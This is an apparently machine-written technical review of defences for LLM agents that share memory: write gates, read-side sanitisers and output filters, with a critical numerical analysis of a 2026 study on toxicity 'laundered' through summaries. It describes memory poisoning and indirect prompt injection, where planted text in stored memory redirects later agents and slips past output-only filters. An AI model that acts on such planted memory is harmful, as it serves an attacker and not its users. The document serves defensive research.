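# Write gates and memory sanitisation for AI agents that share state

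## How agents share state and where a filter can sit

Write gates and memory sanitisation are defences for AI agents that save text from one step of their work and reuse it in another. An agent here is a program built around a large language model. The model receives text and produces a reply or a tool command, and the program carries the result into the next step. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's memory is text that the program saves and later puts back into the model's input. Other agents or users may draw on the same text.

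This saved text is the agents' shared state. It can be a transcript (the raw record of messages), a memory summary (a short text that a model updates after each turn and that replaces the full history), a searchable store of separate records, or ordinary files, such as the notes a coding agent keeps in a project folder. A harmful message in shared state can have an effect each time a later agent reads it. The reader and the writer may never have exchanged a message, in which case a diagram of who messages whom would not show the connection. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. One agent writes an item, which lies dormant for several rounds. The system then promotes it from private to shared memory, and a different agent retrieves it because it looks relevant to a new question.

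### Origins

Language-model agents with written memory became a research subject in 2023. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave 25 simulated townspeople a log of observations in plain English and added the agents' reflections on that log back into it. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation passed from agent to agent, and guests turned up at the right time. The invitation was harmless, but other content could spread the same way. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), published later that year, let the model edit its own memory. When the model's input filled up, the program removed older messages, merged them with the previous summary into a new one, and kept the originals in a searchable database. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) links the memory files of today's coding agents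 to MemGPT's idea of self-managed memory.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that an application retrieves. In July 2024, Chen, Xiang and colleagues presented in *AgentPoison* what they call the first backdoor attack on agents through long-term memory or a knowledge base, with fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) list attackers who get content into memory by asking ordinary questions, or merely by controlling a web page that the agent visits.

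### The loop in symbols

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe the cycle with three operations, which fit transcripts, summaries and record stores alike:

$$z_t = R(S_t, u_t, x_t)$$

$$(y_t, a_t) = f(u_t, x_t, z_t)$$

$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

The index $t$ counts interactions. $S_t$ is the shared state before interaction $t$, $u_t$ is the user the agent is serving, and $x_t$ is that user's request. The read operation $R$ selects part of the state, and $z_t$ is the resulting view, such as the last few messages, the current summary, or three retrieved records. The agent function $f$ turns the request and the view into a reply $y_t$ and, if the agent has tools, actions $a_t$ such as a database query. The write operation $W$ then updates the state to $S_{t+1}$ with whatever the system keeps from the interaction.

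Suppose that $y_3$ contains an insult. $W$ writes $y_3$ into $S_4$, $R$ returns it at interaction 9, and $f$ produces $y_9$ with the insult in its input. If $y_9$ is also hostile, $W$ stores it. Hiding $y_3$ from the user changes none of these steps.

Both $R$ and $W$ come in several kinds, and the kind matters for any defence. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) simulates discussion threads in which an agent reads only the message it is answering, its own branch of the thread, or the whole thread so far. When agents read more of the thread, a bad message stays visible to them for longer.

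$W$ need not copy anything word for word. In the same experiments' memory mode, a model folds each new message $m$ into the running summary $M$:

$$M_t = \mathrm{Summarize}(M_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

The summariser's instructions are to stay under 80 words and capture the key points and tone. This is reasonable for a summary, but keeping the tone can preserve hostility even when the hostile words are gone. Summarising can also make a claim seem more certain. Lin and colleagues report tests in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

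Systems also differ in when agents write to memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models agents that write to memory once, at the end of a session, and read it before the next. The write draws on the whole session, including tool results. A doctored tool result can therefore enter memory even if the agent never repeats it in a reply, and a filter that checks only replies would miss it.

### Where the controls sit

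An *input detector* checks the request $x_t$, and often the documents or tool results that arrive during the task, before the model uses them. *$S^3$* (2026) tested six existing defences and sorted them by the stage they protect. One checked user prompts, and another cleaned tool results before passing them on. None of the six covered more than a few stages.

A *read-side sanitiser* cleans the view $z_t$ just before the model reads it. It doesn't change the store, so it has to run at every read, and an agent that reaches the store by another path gets the uncleaned text. But it can take the current query into account. In the risk score that Xiong and colleagues compute for each memory item, some parts depend on the query and on the other records that compete with the item. Those parts are zero when the item is written, because no query exists yet.

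An *output filter* tests the reply $y_t$ after the model produces it and blocks or replaces it if it looks harmful. Ready-made toolkits combine this with input checks. For example, *guardscope* (2026) names NeMo Guardrails, which moderates inputs and outputs and checks execution.

A *write gate* sits between generation and storage, just before $W$. It determines whether a message enters the state and in what form. Cleaning up later is harder, because one record leaves traces in logs, summaries, search indexes and copies. Lin and colleagues cite LinEra, a system in which deleting a source also makes everything derived from it unreadable. On ten test conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the writer had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

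The last place for a filter is a *check on the finished summary*. Wang and colleagues score each new summary and rewrite it if the score is too high. They also test a "memory gate", which leaves the old summary unchanged when the latest turn is toxic. They group this gate with the controls applied after compression in their results section, but in their appendix formula it scores the turn before the summariser runs. Either way, the gate protects only the summary, and any agent that reads the transcript still sees the raw turn.

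Agents in use tend to rely on output checks. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tabulated ten classes of defence in six open-source coding and web agents. All six had output guardrails (one only in part), and two had input guardrails. The table has no separate class for checks on memory writes. Kim and colleagues favour layers of defence but warn that the layers can interfere with each other. For example, a sanitiser may remove safety instructions that a later guardrail depends on.

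### When an output filter is also a write gate

The terms "output filter" and "write gate" describe different purposes, but sometimes they refer to the same operation, depending on which copy of the message the program saves. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the "output filter" condition replaces a toxic message with a neutral placeholder before the message joins the transcript or reaches the summariser. Later agents read the placeholder, so this output filter is also a write gate that redacts.

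*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses a more common kind of filter. It holds the final reply at delivery, then releases or replaces it. During the run, the filter receives a copy of the agent's activity but does not interrupt normal execution, so a mid-run memory write would go through before the filter returns a verdict.

The shared state can also be bad even when the agent's reply is clean, which leaves an output filter with nothing to act on. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of two agent systems that keep persistent memory files, found that models that refused to carry out a malicious instruction sometimes left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model could pick it up. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separately measures whether an agent encountered an injected instruction, whether its memory retained it, and whether a later decision followed it. An output filter at delivery doesn't directly affect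 any of the three.

### Redacting, rewriting and refusing

When a gate flags a message, it can store nothing, redact the message or rewrite it. Redaction replaces the message, or the offending part, with a placeholder. Later agents can tell that a turn took place, but they lose the removed content, including anything useful in it. Rewriting keeps the useful content and removes the rest. This is usually done by a second language model, whose mistakes then enter the store too.

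Yang and colleagues combine rewriting with refusal. Let $\tau_t$ be the full trace of an interaction, with its request, replies and tool results. Their sanitiser $h$ returns either a cleaned trace or the value NONE:

$$S_{t+1} = \begin{cases} W(S_t, h(\tau_t)) & \text{if } h(\tau_t) \neq \text{NONE} \\ S_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sanitiser is meant to keep the trace's core request, its facts and the steps that led to the solution, and to remove one user's private preferences and conventions. If it cannot separate the two safely, it leaves the state unchanged.

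Authors use these words differently, and "rewrite" is the most likely to mislead. The write gate of Xiong and colleagues can reject, quarantine, rewrite or allow an item. Quarantine keeps the item but makes it inactive. "Rewrite" adds a notice in front of the item saying that the evidence is unverified and lowers the item's rank in later searches, but it leaves the original directive in the text. The rewriting gate of Wang and colleagues is meant to remove the hostile language from what later agents read. A success rate for "rewriting" in one system is therefore weak evidence about the other.

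### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A gate needs a way to tell harmful text from harmless text. Xiong and colleagues use fixed word patterns and data about an item's origin. Wang and colleagues use Detoxify, an open-source classifier that gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and they treat text that scores above 0.5 as toxic. The score rates only the text itself and does not estimate what a later agent will do after reading it.

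Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of harmful texts that the test catches and misses; $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of harmless texts that it flags and passes. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a more sensitive gate usually loses more harmless memory.

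The meaning of these rates also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the gate has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The gate stops 90 harmful messages and stores 10. It also stops 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. In a single chat, each error affects one reply, but in shared state every later reader can access the 10 missed messages and, if the gate refused the 495 harmless ones, no later reader can see them. Rates measured on raw messages also may not hold for summaries, which are a different kind of text.

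### An invented example

In this invented scenario, agents A and B are discussing a draft budget for a user. A answers B with a string of insults, and the classifier scores the turn 0.9, above the threshold of 0.5. The summariser turns the exchange into "A rejects B's figures and doubts that B is arguing in good faith", which scores 0.1. A third agent, C, joins later and has to reply to B. Each row of the table considers one control on its own.

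| Control | Text it scores | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input detector on the user's request | "Discuss this budget" | 0.02 | Passes; A's turn arose inside the system |
| Output filter that changes only what the user sees | A's turn | 0.9 | Hides the insults from the user; the raw turn still enters the state |
| Write gate, or output filter whose placeholder the program saves | A's turn | 0.9 | Keeps the raw turn out of both transcript and summary |
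| Memory gate | A's turn | 0.9 | Leaves the summary unchanged; the transcript keeps the raw turn |
| Check on the finished summary | The summary | 0.1 | Passes |
| Read-side sanitiser, if C reads the transcript | A's turn | 0.9 | Cleans C's view; the store keeps the raw turn |
| Read-side sanitiser, if C reads the summary | The summary | 0.1 | Passes |

The summary contains no insult, but it presents the discussion to C as a quarrel over motives. If C then answers B with suspicion, this is what Wang and colleagues call memory laundering, in which a summary passes the classifier but still makes later replies more hostile. The gap between the invented scores is plausible, since their paper prints traces in which the source message scored above 0.9 and the summary below 0.5.

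Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would make the check act on the summary, but also on every harmless text that scores above 0.05. The rewriter would still have only the summary to work from, and would have to identify the doubt about B's good faith as the thing to remove, when it might equally be a fair report of the discussion. Detection is easier at the write gate because the turn still contains the insults. But the gate depends on those insults. If A had made the same accusation politely and scored 0.4, the turn would have passed every control in the table at the original threshold.

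## Cleaning hostile messages before or after they are summarised

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues tested for memory laundering in simulated political discussions. They also compared the effectiveness of cleaning a message before the summariser reads it with that of cleaning the summary afterwards. In the experiments described here, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote both the messages and the summaries.

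The paper recommends sanitising messages before summarising them. The reasoning is sound, and most of the results support the recommendation. But several of the reported numbers contradict each other, and the comparison behind the recommendation changes other things besides whether cleaning comes before or after summarising. The size of the benefit is therefore much less certain than it appears from the results table.

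### How the experiment works

Each discussion starts from a real post in r/politics, a Reddit forum. Wang and colleagues left out posts that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify, so that any later hostility would have to come from the agents. In the main experiments, the thread is a chain of four messages in which agent A speaks first and B, C and D each answer the agent before them.

The program runs each of 200 discussions twice, with the same post, settings and random seed. A's prompt makes it hostile in one run and neutral in the other. A single pair of runs is weak evidence of the prompt's effect, because once A's messages differ between the runs, the same seed no longer produces the same words from B. But an average difference across all 200 pairs should come from A's prompt.

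This shows whether a hostile opening makes later replies more hostile, but not how the hostility reaches them. To separate the possible routes, Wang and colleagues varied what the later agents could read. In some runs, the agents could read a transcript but had no memory. In others, they could read the running summary but not the message they were answering (the "parent" message). In a third set, they could read both the transcript and the summary.

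*Remembering More* isolates memory differently, by freezing an agent's memory at several points, giving the agent the same test tasks each time, and comparing the results with those of an agent that has no memory. Freezing has the advantage of keeping the agent's own replies out of its memory during the test. In Wang and colleagues' chains, replies can feed back into memory, so a hostile reply from B may become part of what C and D read.

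### The three measures

The *mean shift*, written $\Delta\mu$, is the average toxicity of the later replies in the hostile runs minus the same average in the neutral runs:

$$\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{s=1}^{200}\left(\bar{x}_s^{\,\text{hostile}} - \bar{x}_s^{\,\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Here $s$ indexes the pairs, and $\bar{x}_s$ is the average Detoxify score of the messages that agents other than A wrote in one run. A's own message is left out because including it would make the shift large even when no other agent reacted to A.

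The *sub-threshold propagation gap*, or SPG, makes a similar comparison but keeps only the replies whose author had a summary that scored as clean:

$$\text{SPG}(\tau) = E[\text{tox}(m_t) \mid \text{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{hostile}] - E[\text{tox}(m_t) \mid \text{tox}(M_t) < \tau,\ \text{neutral}]$$

$M_t$ is the summary available when an agent writes message $m_t$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, normally 0.5. SPG is meant to show the harm a monitor would miss if it checked only the summaries.

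The third measure is the *95th percentile* of the later replies' toxicity in the hostile runs, included because an average can hide a few very hostile messages. If 94 of 100 replies score zero and six score 0.9, the mean is 0.054 but the 95th percentile is 0.9.

Suppose B, C and D score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.03 in one hostile run and zero in the neutral run, so the mean shift is 0.31. Suppose also that the summaries they read scored 0.62, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, SPG leaves out B's reply and averages the other two, which gives 0.165. If B's summary had scored 0.40, SPG would have included all three replies and equalled the mean shift. So when every summary passes, SPG is just the difference between two averages. Any gap between SPG and the mean shift must therefore come from averaging over different replies.

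### Clean summaries, hostile replies

With no defence, the summaries in the hostile runs had a mean toxicity of 0.0852, against 0.0007 in the neutral runs, and every summary in both sets scored below 0.5. The replies averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones, so SPG was 0.140. The shift measured per pair was 0.168, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.120 to 0.226. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction, gave a p-value of about 4 in 100 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

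In the traces printed in the paper, the reply after the clean summary is openly toxic. In one trace, the summariser turns A's abuse into a neutral description of a conflict. In another, it removes the insults but keeps the division into "us" and "them". These are chosen examples, so they show what laundering can look like but not how often each kind occurs.

Wang and colleagues are concerned with tone, but *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "laundering" for a different problem. Summarising hides where a claim came from, so text from an outside source appears to have more authority than it does.

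The table gives their results for gpt-4o-mini on the four-message chain. All the controls use a threshold of 0.5.

| What later agents read, and the control | Mean summary score | Mean shift | SPG | Toxicity of final reply | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, no memory | – | 0.2684 | – | 0.1425 | 0.9348 |
| Parent message only, no memory | – | 0.1657 | – | 0.0173 | 0.8969 |
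| Summary only, no parent message | 0.0144 | 0.0115 | 0.0970 | 0.0325 | 0.6775 |
| Transcript and summary, no control | 0.0852 | 0.1678 | 0.1395 | 0.1470 | 0.9309 |
| As above, finished summary rewritten | 0.0121 | 0.0244 | 0.0856 | 0.0445 | 0.4127 |
| As above, "memory gate" | 0.0142 | 0.0413 | 0.1030 | 0.0146 | 0.6775 |
| As above, write gate that redacts | 0.0126 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 | 0.0255 | 0.2628 |
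| As above, write gate that rewrites | 0.0147 | 0.0069 | 0.0006 | 0.0154 | 0.2808 |

Raw messages had the largest effect on the mean. Agents that saw the whole transcript shifted by 0.268, and agents that saw only the summary shifted by 0.012. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) also found that hostile text in the input led to hostile text in the output. It had models play particular social-media users. With no examples of a user's posts, the models produced few toxic replies. When given the user's past posts, they produced toxic replies, and the larger models were often more toxic than the posts they had been shown. That setup encourages imitation, though, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents are answering someone.

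The paper bases its advice on the rows with controls. Rewriting the finished summary cut the mean shift by about 85%, from 0.168 to 0.024, but reduced SPG only from 0.140 to 0.086. A write gate on each turn reduced SPG to 0.0004 with redaction and 0.0006 with rewriting. The table gives no error ranges for those two values, and the difference between them is too small to rank one method above the other.

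### Why the order should matter

Let $g$ be a cleaning step that changes a text only if it scores above the threshold. A system can apply $g$ to the message or to the summary:

$$\text{before:}\quad M_t = \mathrm{Summarize}(M_{t-1},\, g(m_{t-1}))$$

$$\text{after:}\quad M_t = g(\mathrm{Summarize}(M_{t-1},\, m_{t-1}))$$

Cleaning messages before summarising can give a different result from cleaning the summary afterwards, because summarising changes the score. In the invented budget discussion, the insulting turn scored 0.9 and the summary 0.1, so $g$ would change the turn but not the summary. A lower threshold would make $g$ act on the summary too, but the summariser is instructed to report the tone of the discussion, so a rewriter that removes every sign of a quarrel makes the summary less accurate.

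The argument holds only if the classifier can recognise the harm in the original message. It could in the printed traces because A was openly hostile.

### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the figures in the May 2026 version can be checked against each other with simple arithmetic, and at least one of the most important results fails the check.

Wang and colleagues say that the laundering result hardly depends on the threshold. They report an SPG of about 0.14 at each of six thresholds from 0.03 to 0.5, and say that at least 99% of summaries fall below each threshold. This cannot be true at 0.03 if the mean summary score in the hostile runs was 0.0852 and no summary reached 0.5. Let $p$ be the share of summaries at or above 0.03. The mean is highest when those summaries all score just under 0.5 and the rest score just under 0.03, so

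$$0.0852 \le 0.03(1-p) + 0.5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{0.0552}{0.47} \approx 0.117$$

At least 11.7% of the hostile-run summaries must therefore score 0.03 or more. Pooling all the hostile-run summaries with an equal number of neutral ones still leaves at least 5.9% at or above that score, well over the paper's 1% limit. The same calculation at a threshold of 0.05 gives at least 7.8% of the hostile-run summaries. At thresholds of 0.1 and above, the mean no longer contradicts the claim.

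This does not affect the main result at a threshold of 0.5, because no summary is excluded there, but it weakens the claim that a much stricter monitor would also have missed the problem. A monitor set at 0.03 would have flagged more than one in ten of the hostile-run summaries, and SPG at that threshold would have to leave out the replies that followed them, which may well have been the more hostile ones.

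A more serious conflict concerns the runs in which agents read only the summary. These are the runs that should show what memory does by itself. A 95th percentile of 0.6775 means that about 5% of the later replies scored at least that much. Even if all the others scored zero, the mean would be

$$0.05 \times 0.6775 \approx 0.034$$

But the reported mean shift is 0.0115. Where the paper gives an average for the neutral runs, it is about 0.001, so the hostile-run mean would be about 0.0125, roughly a third of the minimum.

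The SPG of 0.097 in these runs doesn't fit either. It is about eight times the mean shift, although every summary scored as clean and the threshold excluded nothing. Even if SPG counted only one reply per chain, always from the same position, and the other two scored zero, it could be at most three times the overall mean, or about 0.038. A fourth reply in each chain would raise that limit to 0.05, still well below 0.097.

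The write-gate rows have the same kind of problem. For redaction, a 95th percentile of 0.2628 requires a mean of at least 0.013, but the reported shift is 0.0031. For rewriting, a 95th percentile of 0.2808 requires a mean of at least 0.014, but the reported shift is 0.0069. To account for these differences, the neutral runs would need to be about ten times as toxic as usual for redaction and about seven times for rewriting. The final reply under redaction has a mean of 0.0255, which alone would add 0.0085 to an average over three replies, more than the whole reported shift.

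Another condition rewrites finished summaries. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the rewriter acts only on summaries that score above 0.5, and no summary in the untreated runs, those without a control, scored that high. The rewriter should therefore have changed almost nothing, except an occasional summary that scored higher by chance. Yet the mean shift fell to 0.024, far below the untreated runs' confidence interval of 0.120 to 0.226, and the mean summary score fell from 0.0852 to 0.0121. The published formula cannot have produced such a large change in summaries like those from the untreated runs.

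This last conflict means that 0.086 is not a usable measurement of what a thresholded check achieves. It does not weaken the advice to clean early, however. If the rule had worked as printed, the check on the finished summary would have left nearly all of the 0.140 gap in place, and the case for cleaning earlier would look stronger.

### What the comparison changes besides the order

Even if every figure were correct, the table would not show how much of the improvement comes from cleaning before summarising, because the write gate also changes what agents read in the transcript.

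In the runs with both transcript and summary, B can read A's raw message as well as the summary. SPG depends only on whether the summary scored as clean, so B's hostile reply still counts towards it when B is answering an insult in the transcript. Some of the headline SPG of 0.140 may therefore come from raw messages. Rewriting the summary leaves those messages in the transcript, while the write gate removes them from it and keeps them from reaching the summariser.

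The "memory gate" makes this easier to see. Wang and colleagues discuss it with the controls applied after compression, but its formula acts earlier:

$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } \text{tox}(m_t) > \tau \\ \mathrm{Summarize}(M_t, m_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The memory gate keeps hostile turns from reaching the summariser, which is the strictest form of cleaning before summarising. SPG was still 0.103, higher than with the rewritten summaries. The write gate that redacts also keeps turns scoring above 0.5 out of the summary, and its SPG was 0.0004. The main difference is that the memory gate leaves the raw turn in the transcript for the next agent. Going by the formula, these results are better evidence about the effect of removing raw messages than about the order of cleaning and summarising.

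The summary-only runs were meant to test whether the summary itself carries hostility. Their mean shift and SPG are both positive, as laundering predicts, but one is about eight times the other, and the 95th percentile contradicts the smaller one. The runs are weak evidence that the effect exists and provide very little information about its size.

The final replies offer some indirect support. Their mean toxicity was 0.017 when agents read only the message they were answering and 0.147 when they also read a summary, although the mean shift was nearly the same in both conditions. This suggests that hostility dies down after a few turns unless a summary keeps it going. The comparison assumes that agents given a summary saw the parent message but no earlier ones, as the row labels suggest. If they saw the whole transcript, they should be compared with the whole-transcript runs without a summary,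 where the final reply averaged 0.143. In that case, the summary added almost nothing.

A better-controlled test would hide the transcript from the later agents in every run. One group would get summaries made from cleaned messages, and the other would get summaries cleaned after they were written. Both groups would use the same rewriter, which would run every time, whatever the score. Any difference between the groups would then come from the order of cleaning and summarising.

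The evidence for write gates against open hostility is stronger than this. With a gate in place, the 95th percentile of reply scores fell from 0.93 to below 0.3, and the toxicity of the final reply fell from 0.147 to 0.026 or less. The exact values are in doubt for the reasons above, but all the measures moved a long way in the same direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues again found the lowest SPG in a condition that cleans turns before storage, although the untreated gap there was only 0.015.

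### Threads with branches

A chain gives A a lot of influence because every later reply descends directly from A's message. Wang and colleagues also simulated threads that branch, with 200 pairs for each arrangement. In one set of runs, agents read all the earlier messages and had no summary. With a single hostile agent, the mean shift was 0.268 in the chain, 0.107 in a tree, 0.034 in a tree with extra links between branches and 0.025 in a thread where each message drew five replies. More hostile messages increased the shift, to 0.225 in the tree. The ranking of the branching threads is uncertain because some of the confidence intervals are wide (0.013 to 0.220 for the tree with one hostile agent), but the shift was clearly above zero in every arrangement.

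The laundering test on a tree used summaries and no controls. The tree had three levels below its root, with three replies to each message above the last level, for 40 messages in all. The summaries had a mean toxicity of 0.016, SPG was 0.049 and the mean shift was 0.039. The final replies averaged only 0.0085. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because hostile framing competes with the content of the other branches, and because the summariser has to compress more when it covers many voices.

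They also argue that SPG is most useful in this case, because someone looking only at the mean shift might conclude that branching had mostly solved the problem. The numbers don't support that argument much, since the mean shift of 0.039 is not far below the SPG of 0.049, and anyone who dismissed the first would probably dismiss the second. The tree result shows that later replies can still be more hostile when the summaries score very low. It doesn't show how much of that increase came from the summaries, because there was no matching run in which agents read the summary alone.

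### What Detoxify can recognise

All of these results depend on Detoxify, whose scores determine which messages the write gate cleans and which summaries count as clean. Its scores for the later replies are also the measure of success. Hostility that Detoxify misses would therefore pass through the gate and go uncounted in the results. The near-zero SPG with a write gate means that the later replies contained little hostility of the kind Detoxify detects.

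According to its model card, Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the Detoxify models, was trained on comments from Wikipedia discussions and Civil Comments, a collection of public comments. Up to ten people rated each comment, and "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader might leave the discussion. The card warns that swear words and insults are likely to produce a high score whatever the author's tone, even in jokes at the author's own expense. A gate built on Detoxify would therefore probably delete some friendly swearing along with the abuse.

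A third-person summary of under 80 words doesn't look much like those comments. Detoxify's developers wrote in *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, published in Scientific American, that the models work well on text similar to their training data and are likely to fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language. So a low score may mean that a summary is harmless or that Detoxify handles that kind of text badly.

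Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested the detector Detoxify on text written by language models. They re-ran an earlier benchmark of hateful and harmless passages about 34 identity groups. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of hateful passages that are flagged with the share of flagged passages that are hateful. One version of Detoxify scored 0.91 on passages from GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on passages from GPT-4. Part of that drop comes from the mix of passages, because about 72% of the usable GPT-3.5 passages were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 ones. A detector that flagged everything would score about 0.84 on the first set and 0.46 on the second. Detoxify did better than that on both, but the fall in F1 does not measure how much harder GPT-4's text is to judge.

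Across the whole benchmark, this version caught 91% of the hateful passages, and about 28% of the passages it flagged were not hateful. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, so a gate fixed at 0.5 might behave differently. Hate speech about identity groups is also a narrower category than hostility between people arguing about politics. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume Detoxify classifies model-written text reliably.

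A second classifier could show whether laundering is a general problem or a weakness of this one detector. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of how to make models less toxic, added ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier trained to find implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, because Detoxify's training data is mostly explicit abuse. If a classifier of that kind flagged Wang and colleagues' summaries and passed the neutral ones, checking the finished summary might work with a better detector. If it passed both, the case for cleaning before summarising would be much stronger. Wang and colleagues say that their measurements need checking with other classifiers and with human judges.

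### Short threads on a simulated forum

The discussions also differ from most settings in which agents use memory. They are short, the agents have no tools, and no search step retrieves old records for a new task. Wang and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a test of deployed systems. Their formal goal is to reduce toxicity while keeping the conversation coherent and relevant, but the gpt-4o-mini table reports only toxicity. A gate that replaced every message with a placeholder would do very well on those measures even though it would remove the entire discussion.

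Simulated threads may also differ from real ones in their pattern of hostility. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with data from Voat, a Reddit-like site. Average toxicity was fairly close, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. But the simulated opening posts averaged 0.116 against 0.031 for the real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic than the real comments. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting from real posts and measuring differences between paired runs. A model still writes the replies, however, so a shift of 0.168 in the simulation does not predict the shift on a real forum.

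The harm is also of only one kind, rudeness, which a toxicity classifier has at least a chance of recognising. An agent with tools can also store a false fact, or an instruction to use the wrong account, in polite language. Nothing in such a record would lead Detoxify to flag it, either before or after it was summarised.

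## Output filters compared with write gates on the same model

None of the gpt-4o-mini runs included an output filter. Wang and colleagues tested one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta published in 2024. They used the same model to test a write gate, summary rewriting and a defence that retrains the model. Retraining requires the model's weights, which OpenAI does not release for gpt-4o-mini.

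The write gate did much better than the output filter. But the paper describes the filter in two incompatible ways, and neither fits the results well, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from where the filter is placed. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) give firmer evidence on what output checks miss, though for a different harm. In *AgentLeak*, they measured how often agents pass private data to each other while the final output stays clean.

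### Training the model to stay civil

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies to the same text, one better and one worse. Earlier methods typically trained a second model to score replies and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with a single loss function, a number that training tries to make smaller:

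$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(m^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

Here $m^+$ is the better reply, $m^-$ is the worse one, and $c$ is the text before them. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the original model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how close the model stays to the original during training.

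At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes $m^+$ more likely relative to $m^-$ than the original did. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the fixed copy also constrains how far the model drifts from the original.

The loss that Wang and colleagues print omits the fixed copy of the original model, so nothing in it ties the model to its earlier behaviour. If the original model gave the civil reply a log-probability of −80 and the hostile one −60, the printed loss would start at 2.13 instead of 0.69. They trained with TRL, a widely used software library whose DPO trainer normally includes the fixed copy, so the omission is probably only in the printed formula.

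For each post and each turn after A's, the paired discussions provide a training pair, with the neutral run's reply as the better one and the hostile run's as the worse. Suppose A insults B over a budget in the hostile run and B returns the insult, while in the neutral run A asks about travel costs and B asks to see the quotes. Training makes the request for quotes more likely after A's insult, and the returned insult less likely.

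The loss has to evaluate both replies after the hostile text, because that is when the model should behave differently. If it evaluated each reply after the text that originally produced it, the model would already assign both a high probability and would learn to keep imitating itself.

Wang and colleagues kept a pair only when the two Detoxify scores differed by more than 0.1. About 68% of the pairs passed, leaving roughly 4,000. Training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and took about six hours on one A100 graphics processor.

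The civil reply in each training pair answers something that A never wrote in the hostile run, so a model could lower its loss by ignoring the previous speaker. The results cover only toxicity, so they would not show this. Detoxify also both selected the training pairs and scored the outcome, and the paper does not describe separating training posts from test posts, so the DPO figures may make DPO look somewhat better than it is.

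### The nine conditions

Each condition uses 200 pairs of four-message chains and a threshold of 0.5. The write gate here rewrites messages, and summary rewriting acts on the finished summary. The figures after ± are standard errors. An average plus or minus two standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

| Condition | Toxicity of final reply | 95th percentile | Mean shift | SPG |
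|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.1207 ± 0.012 | 0.9048 | 0.1302 ± 0.015 | 0.0149 ± 0.008 |
| Output filter | 0.0204 ± 0.004 | 0.6514 | 0.0608 ± 0.010 | 0.0143 ± 0.004 |
| DPO | 0.0601 ± 0.009 | 0.7804 | 0.0605 ± 0.012 | 0.0086 ± 0.006 |
| Write gate | 0.0305 ± 0.006 | 0.1746 | 0.0309 ± 0.007 | 0.0053 ± 0.003 |
| Summary rewriting | 0.0804 ± 0.011 | 0.7628 | 0.0807 ± 0.013 | 0.0027 ± 0.002 |
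| Write gate and summary rewriting | 0.0202 ± 0.004 | 0.1374 | 0.0108 ± 0.004 | 0.0012 ± 0.001 |
| Write gate and DPO | 0.0154 ± 0.003 | 0.2030 | 0.0159 ± 0.004 | 0.0036 ± 0.002 |
| Summary rewriting and DPO | 0.0402 ± 0.007 | 0.4946 | 0.0407 ± 0.008 | 0.0018 ± 0.001 |
| All three | 0.0106 ± 0.002 | 0.1025 | 0.0059 ± 0.003 | 0.0014 ± 0.001 |

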